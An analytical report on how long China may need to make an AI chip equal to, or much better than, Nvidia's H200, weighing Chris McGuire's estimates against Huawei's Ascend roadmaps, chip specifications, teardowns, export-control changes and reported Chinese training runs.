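# How long China needs to make a chip equal to Nvidia's H200, and a much better one

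## The estimate and what would count as an equal chip

The H200 is a processor for training and running large AI models. The American company Nvidia designed it and released it in 2024, and the Taiwanese contract manufacturer TSMC makes it. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of such chips to China, and it and its allies also restrict sales of the machines used to make them. How soon Chinese firms can make an equal chip is therefore a test of how well those controls work.

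On 8 December 2025, President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The next day, Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, gave two estimates at its briefing for journalists, *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race*. He said China "doesn't plan to make a chip as good as the H200" in the next two years, or by December 2027. He also said "it's not clear that China's going to be able to make" one "dramatically better than the H200 for the next decade", or until December 2035.

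McGuire based his two-year estimate on the public roadmap of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. The roadmap schedules Huawei's first chip to surpass the H200 for the last quarter of 2027, though McGuire added that Huawei would not really field such a chip until 2028. Huawei could beat or miss its schedule, and another Chinese designer could get there first. The ten-year estimate is about China's ability to make a much better chip, and McGuire hedged it. He said only that the outcome was unclear, so even a far better Chinese chip in 2030 would not strictly prove him wrong. As a forecast, the estimate roughly means that nobody should count on such a chip before 2036.

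Some sources describe Huawei's roadmap as a plan, and others treat it as a limit on what China can make. McGuire's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, refers to what Huawei "plans to make for at least two years". His longer article, *China's AI Chip Deficit*, says Huawei "will not be able" to beat the H200 for two years, but its evidence is again the roadmap. Members of Congress cited that article in a January 2026 letter to the Commerce Secretary (Office of Rep. Amo, 2026) for the claim that China "will be unable" to match the H200's processing power until 2028. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) stays closer to the evidence, saying that Huawei does not plan to match the H200 until the fourth quarter of 2027 "at the earliest".

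The trade that Trump approved started slowly and has now stopped. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, set the terms in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It would review H200 applications case by case instead of presuming denial, limit shipments to China to half of those to American customers, and require an independent US laboratory to test the chips. Beijing resisted. Chinese customs officials told agents that the chips could not enter the country, according to a Reuters report cited in Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200*. Wang and Delach found in *Acceleration or Autonomy?* that Chinese commentators objected to lost sales for domestic chips, possible backdoors, lock-in with Nvidia's software, and dependence on a supply that Washington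 can cut off. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came only in August, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that shipments had ended, and gave no reason. By then about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 19 November a US rule took effect that also restricts Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

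### The parts of an AI chip

An AI chip, as sold, is several pieces of silicon in one package. The largest piece, the logic die, does the arithmetic. A manufacturer prints many identical dies on a round silicon wafer and then cuts them apart. The H200 has one logic die, which Nvidia calls GH100, and six stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. Each stack is a pile of thin memory dies with vertical wires running through them, and it supplies data to the logic die far faster than ordinary memory could. The H100, released in 2022, has the same logic die and five stacks of an older type of memory. The H200 therefore does arithmetic no faster than the H100, but it holds more data and reads it more quickly.

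A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. The names ("7 nm", "4 nm") no longer match the size of any part of a transistor, but a smaller number still means a denser and more efficient chip. TSMC makes the H200 on a 4 nm process. According to McGuire, SMIC, China's leading maker of logic chips, cannot get past 7 nm because export controls deny it the necessary tools. Nvidia last used a 7 nm process for the A100, which came out in 2020.

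Yield is the share of dies, or of finished packages, that work. Defects fall more or less at random across a wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one than a small die, and AI dies are among the largest made. Packaging causes further losses, because one bad connection can waste a good logic die along with all the memory around it. A manufacturer with poor yield can still demonstrate a working chip, but it will have fewer to sell, and each will cost more.

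How fast a chip appears to be depends on the number format. FP16, FP8 and FP4 store each number in 16, 8 and 4 bits. With fewer bits, a chip can do more operations per second but usually makes more errors. The Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, supports FP16 and FP8. Its successor, Blackwell, adds FP4.

Nvidia lists three main figures for the H200: 141 gigabytes (GB) of memory, 4.8 terabytes per second (TB/s) of memory bandwidth, and 1,979 trillion FP8 operations per second. The last is the "dense" figure, which leaves out a shortcut for skipping zeros that doubles the advertised speed. US regulators turn it into a single measure, total processing performance (TPP), by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number:

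TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

At FP16 the H200 does half as many operations as at FP8, on numbers twice as long, so the product is the same. The formula multiplies the two so that a maker cannot double a chip's score just by quoting a smaller format. Where the formats give different products, the highest one counts. A Bernstein Research report covered by the South China Morning Post also gives the H200 a TPP of 15,832 and places it above every chip that Chinese vendors then had on the market. The January rule covers chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of bandwidth, both about a third higher than the H200's figures.

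Processing power usually limits training, while memory bandwidth usually limits inference, the running of a finished model. For example, if a language model fills the H200's 141 GB of memory, and the chip must read all of it to produce each token (a word or piece of a word), each read takes about 29 milliseconds at 4.8 TB/s. A single user can then get at most 34 tokens a second, however fast the logic die is. Operators reduce the effect of this limit by serving many users with each pass through memory, but they cannot remove it. A Chinese chip with the H200's TPP but much slower memory would therefore be a weak substitute for most inference work.

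The size of the H200's lead also depends on which chip it is compared with. McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations briefing that the H200 was "six times better than the best chip available to China right now." In his written version, he specifies the best American chip available there, which was the H20, a Hopper chip that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy export rules. The H200's lead over Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, was much smaller. The Institute for Progress puts it at about 32% in processing power and 50% in memory bandwidth.

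### Three senses of "equal"

*Specification parity* means that a Chinese chip's published figures at least equal those of the H200: 15,832 TPP, 4.8 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 141 GB of memory. McGuire's two-year estimate concerns specification parity, since it relies on a roadmap, which contains little besides such figures. People can still disagree about whether a chip has reached parity, because it can match the H200 on one figure and fall short on another. McGuire compares processing performance and memory bandwidth. The Bureau of Industry and Security asks exporters for those two figures plus memory capacity, power consumption and the speed of the links between chips. Link speed matters a good deal in training, where thousands of chips must exchange results continually.

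*Working parity* means that the chip does real training and inference as well as an H200. A chip's performance in use can fall well short of its published figures, as it does with Huawei's 910C. If the H200 has 32% more processing power than the 910C, the 910C has about 76% of the processing power of an H200, or of an H100, which has the same logic die. Yet McGuire reports that researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek concluded that the 910C performs only 60% as well as an H100. The Institute for Progress attributes the wider gap in practice to poorer reliability and buggy software that is hard to fix, especially in large clusters. Huawei could improve the software without changing the chip, so working parity may come a few months or several years after specification parity.

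*Volume parity* means that China can make as many H200-class chips as its developers want, using its own supply chain. This is probably the sense that matters most for policy. McGuire said at the briefing that "one single H200 chip doesn't actually matter", because the value lies in aggregating large numbers of them. The Institute for Progress estimated that China would make 1 to 4% as many AI chips as the United States in 2025, and 1 to 2% as many in 2026. McGuire cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could obtain as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it lacked enough HBM. He also writes that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Chips made from those dies add to China's computing power but are not evidence of what China can manufacture.

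Volume parity has no fixed threshold because demand keeps growing. McGuire's scenario for open H200 exports, three million chips in 2026, gives some idea of the scale. Even if Huawei launches an H200-class chip in late 2027 as planned, Chinese developers could remain short of such chips for years.

### What "dramatically better" could mean

McGuire gave no number for "dramatically better". It could mean two, three or five times the H200's performance. It could also mean matching a later Nvidia generation, either Blackwell, which Nvidia brought out in 2025, or its successor, Rubin.

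McGuire's comparisons give a rough conversion between the two readings. The 910C's TPP is about 12,000 (15,832 divided by 1.32). McGuire put the best American chip of late 2025 at about five times the best Chinese one, which gives Blackwell about 60,000, or 3.8 times the H200. He expected Nvidia's lead to reach seventeen times by the second half of 2027. If the 910C is still Huawei's strongest chip then, Rubin comes to about 204,000, or thirteen times the H200. The Blackwell figure depends on FP4, in which the Institute for Progress says the top Blackwell chip does three times as many operations as in FP8. In FP8, its TPP is a third lower, or about 2.5 times the H200's. In December 2025 the institute knew of no frontier developer that trained large models in FP4 in a way that used this extra speed.

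How much the choice matters depends on how fast Chinese chips improve after they match the H200. If performance then grows at a steady yearly rate *g*, reaching *m* times the H200's performance takes another ln(*m*) / ln(1 + *g*) years. The table applies this formula to three illustrative growth rates, which are not forecasts.

| Threshold | TPP | Years if performance doubles yearly | Years at 40% a year | Years at 20% a year |
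|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the H200 | 31,664 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Three times the H200 | 47,496 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Blackwell (FP4) | about 60,000 | 1.9 | 4.0 | 7.3 |
| Five times the H200 | 79,160 | 2.3 | 4.8 | 8.8 |
| Rubin (FP4) | about 204,000 | 3.7 | 7.6 | 14.0 |

If China matches the H200 in December 2027, eight years remain before McGuire's decade runs out. If its chips then improved by 40% a year, China would pass every threshold in time, though it would only just reach Rubin. At 20% a year, it would double the H200's performance in 2031 but would not reach five times that performance until late 2036, after the decade ends. Two people who agree on everything about Chinese manufacturing could therefore disagree about the ten-year estimate because they have different thresholds in mind.

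McGuire expects slow growth. He argues in his article that the 910B and 910C are already among the most powerful chips anyone has made at 7 nm, and that further gains at that node will be increasingly hard to get. His argument is about silicon, but TPP is a property of the finished chip, so a designer who cannot pack transistors more densely can still raise it by putting more dies into one package, with drawbacks in power, memory and yield. Whether a package with four mediocre dies counts as a dramatically better chip is partly subjective, but a developer who wants computing power would mostly care about the price and the electricity bill.

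A stricter test would require a Chinese chip to match whatever Nvidia is selling at the time. The research group Epoch AI expects Huawei to trail Nvidia by three to four years through 2030. On that forecast, Huawei would reach Blackwell's level in 2028 or 2029 but would still fail the stricter test in 2030. However, McGuire spoke of a chip better than the H200, which is a fixed standard, and the superior chip he mentioned alongside it was Blackwell. The fairest reading of his words is probably a chip two and a half to four times as good as the H200.

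## What the published chip roadmaps show

### Where the two years came from

At the annual Huawei Connect conference on 18 September 2025, Eric Xu, one of the company's rotating chairmen, announced a three-year schedule for its Ascend chips. Fortune (2025) reported that the Ascend 950PR would come out in the first quarter of 2026, the 950DT at the end of that year, the 960 in the fourth quarter of 2027 and the 970 in the fourth quarter of 2028.

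McGuire compared these dates with a roadmap that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had presented in March 2025. For each year from 2023 to 2029, he compared the TPP and memory bandwidth of the best chip that each company sold, or planned to sell, in the first half of the year. The first Huawei chip to beat the H200 in that comparison was the 960, and the two-year estimate is the time left until its launch. His later date of 2028 adds some months for the chip to become widely available.

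The Institute for Progress took its date from the same roadmap, so its agreement with McGuire is not independent confirmation. Other Chinese designers were further behind than Huawei. McGuire puts the best chip from Cambricon, one of the larger designers, at 80% of the performance of Nvidia's A100, from 2020. The estimate therefore depended almost entirely on Huawei's announced plans and could change whenever Huawei revised them.

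### The schedule of September 2026

Huawei changed its chip roadmap on 17 September 2026. David Wang, its deputy chairman, announced the changes in *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation*, his opening keynote at Huawei Connect. According to the company's Chinese account of the speech, published by e-works as *智启新未来，打造智能世界的硅基黑土地*, work on the 960 had gone faster than expected. The 960DT version would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of plan, and the 960PR version in the third quarter, one quarter ahead. The 970 would come out in 2028 and a new chip, the 980, in 2029.

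The two versions suit different kinds of work. A language model first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), then produces the reply one token at a time (decode). Prefill mostly needs arithmetic, while decode mostly needs memory bandwidth. The 950PR is for prefill and has slower, cheaper memory. Chips labeled "DT", for decode and training, have the fast memory. The DT versions are the relevant ones to compare with the H200.

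The first 960 chip, the 960DT, is now due nine months before the only date Huawei had given for the series. *华为“韬定律”新进展*, from Tencent's technology news service (腾讯科技), notes that the 2025 roadmap had one date for both versions of the 960, so it is unclear how far the DT version itself has moved. The order of release has also changed. The PR version of the 950 came first, which Epoch AI attributes to a shortage of HBM in early 2026. Putting the DT version first this time suggests that Huawei expects to have enough HBM for it by early 2027, at least for a launch.

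"Ready" is also imprecise. Reuters' *China's Huawei Sets 2027 Launch For New AI Chips As it Targets* (2026) treats the new dates as launches, but a chip can launch well before a customer can order thousands of them. The 950DT gives some idea of the delay. The 2025 roadmap scheduled it for the fourth quarter of 2026. On the day of Wang's keynote, Xu told foreign journalists that the large systems built from it were still in testing. He said large-scale supply of those systems would start "at the end of this year or early next year", according to Huawei's summary, Media OutReach Newswire's *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026).

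These systems, which Huawei calls SuperPoDs, wire together hundreds or thousands of chips to work as one computer. Wang said in his speech that the 950 SuperPoD was already in commercial use at scale, which is hard to reconcile with Xu's answer. Perhaps Wang meant smaller systems. The one Huawei exhibited in July 2026 had 1,024 chips, according to 腾讯科技, compared with 8,192 in the full version.

So far, Huawei has roughly kept to its 2025 schedule. According to Epoch AI, the 950PR was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026, as planned, and the 950DT looks likely to arrive on time or about a quarter late. That record makes an early 960DT more believable. But if Huawei starts supplying the 950DT in bulk around the turn of the year, the 960DT would be ready within months, and few customers could expect to receive both. Xu said he believed that a lot of Chinese model training would run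 on 950DT systems from 2027, so he evidently did not expect the 960DT to replace them immediately.

McGuire's two-year estimate matched Huawei's plans in December 2025 but no longer did nine months later. It is too early to tell whether it will prove correct as a forecast. If the 960DT takes as long to reach customers as McGuire allowed for the 960, it will be widely available around the middle of 2027. A two-quarter delay would still fall within his two years, which end in December 2027.

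### The chips side by side

The table lists the published figures for the H200 and Huawei's chips, and gives each chip's TPP and memory bandwidth as a multiple of the H200's.

| Chip | Date | TPP | Multiple of H200 | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Multiple of H200 | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 2024 | 15,832 | 1.00 | 4.8 | 1.00 | 141 |
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | about 12,000 | 0.76 | 3.2 | 0.67 | 128 |
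| Ascend 950PR | Q1 2026 | 8,000 | 0.51 | 1.6 | 0.33 | 128 |
| Ascend 950DT | Q4 2026 | 8,000 | 0.51 | 4.0 | 0.83 | 144 |
| Ascend 960DT | Q1 2027 | about 16,000 | 1.01 | 9.6 | 2.00 | 288 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | about 32,000 | 2.02 | 14.4 | 3.00 | 288 |

The figures for the 950 come from Epoch AI, which puts both versions at 1,000 trillion FP8 operations per second. The 960DT's memory figures come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти выйдут в начале 2027* (2026), and the 970's come from Tom's Hardware. The TPP figures for the 960DT and 970 depend on Huawei doubling computing power with each generation, as it has promised.

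The 960DT's TPP is only about 1% above the H200's, and Huawei's totals for whole SuperPoDs, taken at face value, would put it slightly below. Wang said that a SuperPoD of 4,096 Ascend 960 chips would deliver up to 8 exaflops in FP8, or 8 million trillion operations per second. That is 1,953 trillion per chip, for a TPP of 15,625. The 2025 plan, as Converge Digest summarised it, was for 30 exaflops from 15,488 chips, which implies a TPP of 15,496. Huawei most likely rounds its totals down, as it did when it advertised 8 exaflops for the 8,192-chip version of the 950 SuperPoD, where the exact total was 8.19. If so, the 960DT does 2,000 trillion operations per second and has a TPP of 16,000. Even then, it would fall short of the H200's processing power if the finished chip ran 2% slower than planned.

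The 960DT's lead over the H200 is much larger in memory speed. The chip would read a 141 GB model in about 15 milliseconds, half the H200's time, which would double the maximum rate at which a single user can get tokens. On paper, the 960DT therefore matches one H200 for training and about two for much inference work.

On paper, link speed probably will not limit it either. Epoch AI calculates from Huawei's 2025 figures that each 960 can send 1.1 TB/s to other chips, compared with 0.9 TB/s for Blackwell. But Nvidia's figure holds between any two of the 72 chips in a rack, even when all are sending at once. Huawei's is the rate at which a chip can send data into a much larger shared network, parts of which may be congested.

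### Why the 950 fell below the 910C

On Huawei's roadmap, the 950 has a third less TPP than the 910C, the chip it replaces, mainly because it contains less silicon. According to Epoch AI, the 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 has two of about 400. Total logic area therefore fell by about 40%, more than TPP did, so the 950 has about 11% more TPP per square millimetre.

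Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies to improve yield. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, whereas Huawei has to rely far more on SMIC's less mature process for the 950. McGuire, working from the roadmap alone, suggested that Huawei might be struggling to make advanced chips at home, and that TSMC might have made most or even all of the 910B and 910C chips. If so, the 950 is a better baseline for Chinese manufacturing than the 910C. The 950 has half the processing power of an H200.

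This makes the step to the 960 larger than it first appears. The 960 needs a third more TPP than the 910C but twice as much as the 950, and Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 950 and the 960 on the same process. At the 950's output per square millimetre, a TPP of 16,000 takes about 1,600 square millimetres of logic. That is either four dies of the 950's size in one package or two close to the largest a lithography machine can print, which is about 850 square millimetres. A better design or a faster clock could reduce the area somewhat. Otherwise Huawei must give up much of the silicon it saved with the 950, and the 960DT will show whether yields have improved enough to make that practical.

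TPP also overstates the 950's drop in performance from the 910C. The 910C has no native support for FP8 or FP4. Its TPP of 12,000 corresponds to 750 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and it runs no faster on smaller ones. The 950 does 1,000 trillion in FP8 and 2,000 trillion in FP4, so a developer who can work in FP8, as many now do, gets a third more operations per second from the newer chip. According to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025), Huawei also made the links between chips two and a half times as fast. Epoch AI notes that Huawei used some of the smaller die for circuits that make the 950 easier to program for people used to Nvidia's chips.

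McGuire wrote that Huawei's chip for 2026 would "actually be worse than its best chip today". That is true when the chips are compared by TPP, and the 950PR also has only half the 910C's memory bandwidth. But the 950DT has more memory and more bandwidth than the 910C, and is probably the better chip for FP8 work. The H200 still does about twice as many FP8 operations per second as the 950DT.

### The 960 and 970 as "dramatically better" chips

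Whether these chips count as "dramatically better" depends on what multiple of the H200's performance is required. The 960DT has only 1.01 times the H200's processing power and reaches double only in memory. The 970, due in 2028, would have twice the processing power and three times the memory bandwidth. It would qualify if the threshold were double, but only its memory would meet a threshold of three times.

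The alternative is to ask when Huawei reaches Blackwell. Epoch AI gives the B300, the strongest Blackwell chip, 13,500 trillion FP4 operations per second and 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth. Its TPP is therefore 54,000 in FP4, a little less than the 60,000 that McGuire's rounded ratio implies, and 36,000 in FP8. The 960DT would have 30% of the B300's processing power in FP4 and 44% in FP8, and the 970 would have 59% and 89%. Both Huawei chips would have more memory bandwidth than the B300. Epoch AI, too, expects the 970 to be the first Ascend to come close to Blackwell, though it compares the chip with the weaker B200.

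Wang promised that computing power would keep doubling with the 970 and 980, which would give the 980 about 64,000 TPP in 2029. That is four times the H200's figure and 19% more than the B300's, even when the B300 is measured in FP4. If McGuire is most fairly read as meaning a chip two and a half to four times as good as the H200, Huawei plans to make one six years before his decade ends. Huawei could also fall well short of its promise and still be in time. If computing power grew by 50% a generation instead of 100%, and Huawei released one generation a year after the 960, its chips would reach 24,000 TPP in 2028, 36,000 in 2029 and 54,000 in 2030.

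The roadmap used for the two-year estimate therefore contradicts the ten-year estimate. McGuire can hold both if he assumes that Huawei will at best match its roadmap and will fall well short of it in the later years. He does expect little improvement, because SMIC's process is stuck. But Huawei now says it is ahead of its own 2025 dates, which makes it harder to defend treating the roadmap as a best case.

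But doubling performance twice is harder than bringing a launch forward. The process that Epoch AI expects SMIC to use for the 970 packs transistors only about 20% more densely than the one for the 950 and 960, so most of the fourfold gain from the 950 to the 970 would have to come from bigger dies or more of them. By the same rough arithmetic as for the 960, a TPP of 32,000 would need about 2,700 square millimetres of logic, which is more than three dies of the maximum size, compared with two in Blackwell. Huawei has scheduled its first Ascend with stacked logic for 2030, too late to help with the 970 or the 980. The ten-year estimate therefore depends mainly on whether Chinese factories can put that much working silicon into one package at a bearable cost, and a roadmap doesn't show whether they can.

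### The gap with Nvidia

Nvidia's chips are improving at the same time. Rubin was due in the second half of 2026 and has 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth. A larger version, Rubin Ultra, comes next. Nvidia expects to ship the chip after that, Feynman, in 2028, reportedly with stacked logic dies.

Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's lead will grow from 6.75 times in 2026 to about 17.5 times in 2027. This is close to McGuire's forecast of seventeen times, but largely by accident, because the two compare Nvidia with different Huawei chips. McGuire uses the 910C, which he treats as Huawei's best chip by TPP until the 960 arrives, so his ratio implies about 204,000 TPP for Nvidia. Epoch AI uses the weaker 950, so its ratio implies about 140,000. The table shows how the gap changes with the comparison chip.

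| Huawei chip | Nvidia's lead if its 2027 chip has 140,000 TPP (implied by Epoch AI) | Nvidia's lead if it has 204,000 TPP (implied by McGuire) |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 11.7 times | 17 times |
| Ascend 950 | 17.5 times | 25.5 times |
| Ascend 960DT | 8.8 times | 12.8 times |
| Ascend 970 | 4.4 times | 6.4 times |

If the 960DT ships in early 2027, Nvidia's lead that year would be about ninefold by Epoch AI's figures, half of what Epoch forecast. By McGuire's figures it would be about thirteenfold, a quarter less than he forecast. His graphs count the best chip on sale in the first half of each year, so the 960 would move from 2028 to 2027. The effect is temporary, because the old schedule already had the 960 arriving in the fourth quarter of 2027. The last row of the table is a little unfair to Nvidia, which should have Rubin Ultra or Feynman on sale by the time the 970 appears.

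These ratios use FP4, where Nvidia's lead is greatest. In FP8, the B300 is 4.5 times as fast as the 950, compared with 6.75 times in FP4. Nvidia's lead in memory bandwidth is smaller still. Rubin has 5.5 times the bandwidth of the 950DT but only 2.3 times that of the 960DT. Huawei has evidently found it easier to promise fast memory than fast logic, though it has not yet shipped a product with the 960's memory.

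Epoch AI wrote before the new schedule came out, so it still lists the 960 SuperPoD for the fourth quarter of 2027. Its estimate that Huawei trails Nvidia by three to four years through 2030 probably still holds, because for the later years it depends on the 970, which Huawei still plans for 2028. The 960DT would match the H100's arithmetic performance more than four years after Nvidia began shipping the H100, and would exceed Blackwell's memory bandwidth a little over two years after the B200 came out.

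### What a roadmap leaves out

Roadmaps are promises, and Huawei has a motive to promise early dates because they encourage Chinese developers to write software for Ascend now. It may also have a motive to understate its chips' performance. *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster* (Cooter, 2026) mentions suggestions that Huawei has deliberately played down the power of its individual chips to avoid sanctions. Outsiders cannot easily tell which motive is stronger.

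Specifications also change between announcement and sale, even for Nvidia. Epoch AI cites reports that Nvidia's denser Rubin Ultra racks have slipped to 2028, and that the chip, first announced with 1 TB of memory, may ship with as little as 192 GB because HBM is scarce and expensive. Huawei has less HBM to work with. It lists the 950DT with either 144 GB or 96 GB, and Epoch AI assumes that the ones shipping in 2026 have 96 GB, which would be about a third less than an H200 has. Most comparisons use the 144 GB version, which has slightly more memory than an H200.

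The 960DT's 288 GB could shrink in the same way. Wang said the new SuperPoD has up to one petabyte of HBM, or 244 GB for each of its 4,096 chips. At 288 GB per chip, the total would be 1.18 petabytes, so Wang may have rounded the figure, or the chips may have less memory than planned. The new SuperPoD is also much smaller than the one in the 2025 plan, which had 15,488 chips and nearly four times the computing power. Huawei calls the new one the Atlas 960E on its event page, so a larger model may still follow. Tom's Hardware noted in its account of the 2025 roadmap that the 970's detailed specifications were still in development.

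Peak figures are also a poor guide to the speed developers get, as the 910C showed, and a launch date does not show how many chips will be available. McGuire's extra months for wide availability were a guess about quantity, and the new schedule does not make that quantity easier to estimate. When the journalists asked Xu how Huawei would persuade Chinese companies to train on Ascend, he said that would depend on supply: "We can only supply based on how much that's produced." He added that Huawei could not meet demand in China, so it had no plans for a full expansion abroad.

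## What tests and teardowns of Chinese chips show

### Who made the Ascend 910C

Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, came close to Nvidia's H100 on paper, but a teardown showed it to be weak evidence that China could already make such a chip itself. TechInsights (2025), a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to find out who made them and how, announced in August that it had finished its first analyses of the 910C. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that in several samples, TSMC had made the logic dies, and the memory, an older generation of HBM, came from Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea.

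Outsiders have opened several 910Cs, but SMIC may have made the dies in some of the others. The 910C consists of two 910B processors in one package, and McGuire said in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that he did not know how many of the 910Bs came from SMIC. Still, the chip's specifications do not prove that China could make a near-H100 chip in 2025, because the opened samples used Taiwanese logic and Korean memory.

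Chip design has not been Huawei's main problem. McGuire told ChinaTalk that in 2019 Huawei designed what was, on paper, the most powerful AI chip in the world, and TSMC made it. He said that after Huawei lost access to TSMC, it made no AI chips until 2024.

### The 950 under test

The Ascend 950 is a better guide to what China can make if SMIC makes its logic, as Epoch AI expects. There seems to be no public teardown yet to confirm this. TechInsights has taken apart the Kirin 9030, a phone processor that SMIC made with N+3, the process Epoch AI expects for the 950. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concluded in March that N+3 was good enough for phones but would not be viable for data-centre chips, because their much larger dies would have low yields. But Huawei was already mass-producing the 950PR that quarter, according to Epoch AI. Low yields may still make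 the chip expensive to produce.

Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, tested a 950PR for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Their chip had 28 "cube" cores, which multiply matrices, and 56 "vector" cores, which do most of the other arithmetic. They timed each core's reads along a chain of memory addresses, in which each read gives the location of the next. The cores fell into two groups, each with similar timings, which is consistent with the chip having two separate logic dies.

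Huawei uses two dies in the 950PR to reach about half the computing power of an H100. The investor newsletter Convequity had guessed in *Huawei Ascend AI Chip Roadmap & System level performance data* that the chip had a single die about as powerful as an H100, and McGuire had also mentioned a single die as a possibility. A single die that strong would have been a large advance for SMIC.

Shan and Patel also found many versions of the 950, with different numbers of cores and different amounts of memory and cache, though some may exist only for testing. They attribute the variety to manufacturing losses, since only a fraction of the dies and memory stacks meet Huawei's target. Huawei therefore sorts both into grades and pairs weaker dies with weaker memory. Nvidia sorts only its logic dies.

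The Atlas 350, an accelerator card built around the 950PR, fits this explanation. Tom's Hardware lists it at 1,560 trillion FP4 operations per second, 112 GB of memory and 1.4 TB/s of bandwidth. Huawei had announced 2,000 trillion, 128 GB and 1.6 TB/s for the chip. The card's TPP is therefore 6,240, or 39% of the H200's, compared with 51% for the chip as announced. If the 960DT fell short of its announced computing power by the same share, its TPP would be about 12,500, a fifth below specification parity. Huawei may avoid this by saving its best dies for the DT version, but then it would have fewer chips to sell.

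Huawei claims that the Atlas 350 is 2.87 times as fast as Nvidia's H20. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody can verify the figure, because it is for FP4, a format the H20 does not support. Reuters has reported that the 950PR clearly outperforms the H20 but trails the H200, according to Domain-b's *DeepSeek V4 puts Huawei Ascend 950PR at center of China's AI race*. The chips' specifications suggest the same ranking.

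### DeepSeek's two findings about older Ascends

DeepSeek's estimate that a 910C performs 60% as well as an H100 is weaker evidence than it looks. DeepSeek has since deleted the reports behind it, and no details of the test are available, according to XPU.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910*, which mentions the figure in a discussion of inference. XPU.pub also notes that 60% is about the ratio of the two chips' peak speeds in a 16-bit format. If so, the 910C may reach about the same share of its peak speed in practice as the H100 does.

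Sources disagree about the 910C's peak speed. Tom's Hardware gives up to 800 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which is 81% of an H100. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) uses a rating that works out at 600 trillion, or 61%. DeepSeek's 60% is about a quarter lower than the higher rating predicts, but close to what the lower one predicts.

The significance of DeepSeek's 60% figure also depends on which part of inference the company measured. Reaching 60% of the H100's performance would be unsurprising for reading prompts but a serious shortfall for producing replies, because the 910C's memory bandwidth is only a little worse than the H100's, according to McGuire's comments to ChinaTalk. The 910C would do even worse against the H200.

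Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Slow chips alone would have made the run take longer, so the failure to finish it suggests problems with software or reliability, which do not appear in a chip's specifications.

### Models that Chinese chips trained or served in 2026

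In 2026, several developers reported successful training on Chinese chips. Most of the reports are about post-training, which adjusts an already trained model, rather than pre-training, the far larger computation in which a model first learns from trillions of tokens.

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes one such run, which adjusted every parameter of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller version of DeepSeek's V4 model, on 128 Ascend 910Cs. The run completed all 800 steps without skipping any or producing invalid numbers. Each step used 128 sequences of at most 8,192 tokens, so the run covered no more than 840 million tokens. James (2026) reported in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* that, according to the Shenzhen government, a larger project used 1,000 Ascend 910Cs to post-train that model. But Feng (2026) wrote in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in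 leap for China's AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded with inference and were still struggling with training.

The strongest counterexample comes from the food-delivery company Meituan. Its *LongCat-2.0* describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active for each token. Meituan pre-trained the model on more than 35 trillion tokens, over 40,000 times as many as in the SLAI run, and says it never had to go back to an earlier checkpoint. According to Reuters' *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*, the company used a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips but did not name their maker.

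Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, checked whether the account was plausible. A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic for training at six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

Cunningham assumed that the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed while working, a figure Huawei had reported for a run on about 6,000 Ascends, and that failures and restarts took up a good part of the time. This gave an estimate of about 1.7 million chip-days, or 33 days on 50,000 chips, which agrees with Meituan's statement that training took "millions of accelerator-days". But Meituan has not published the run's duration, utilization or number of failures, so outsiders cannot work out how many H200s would have done the same job.

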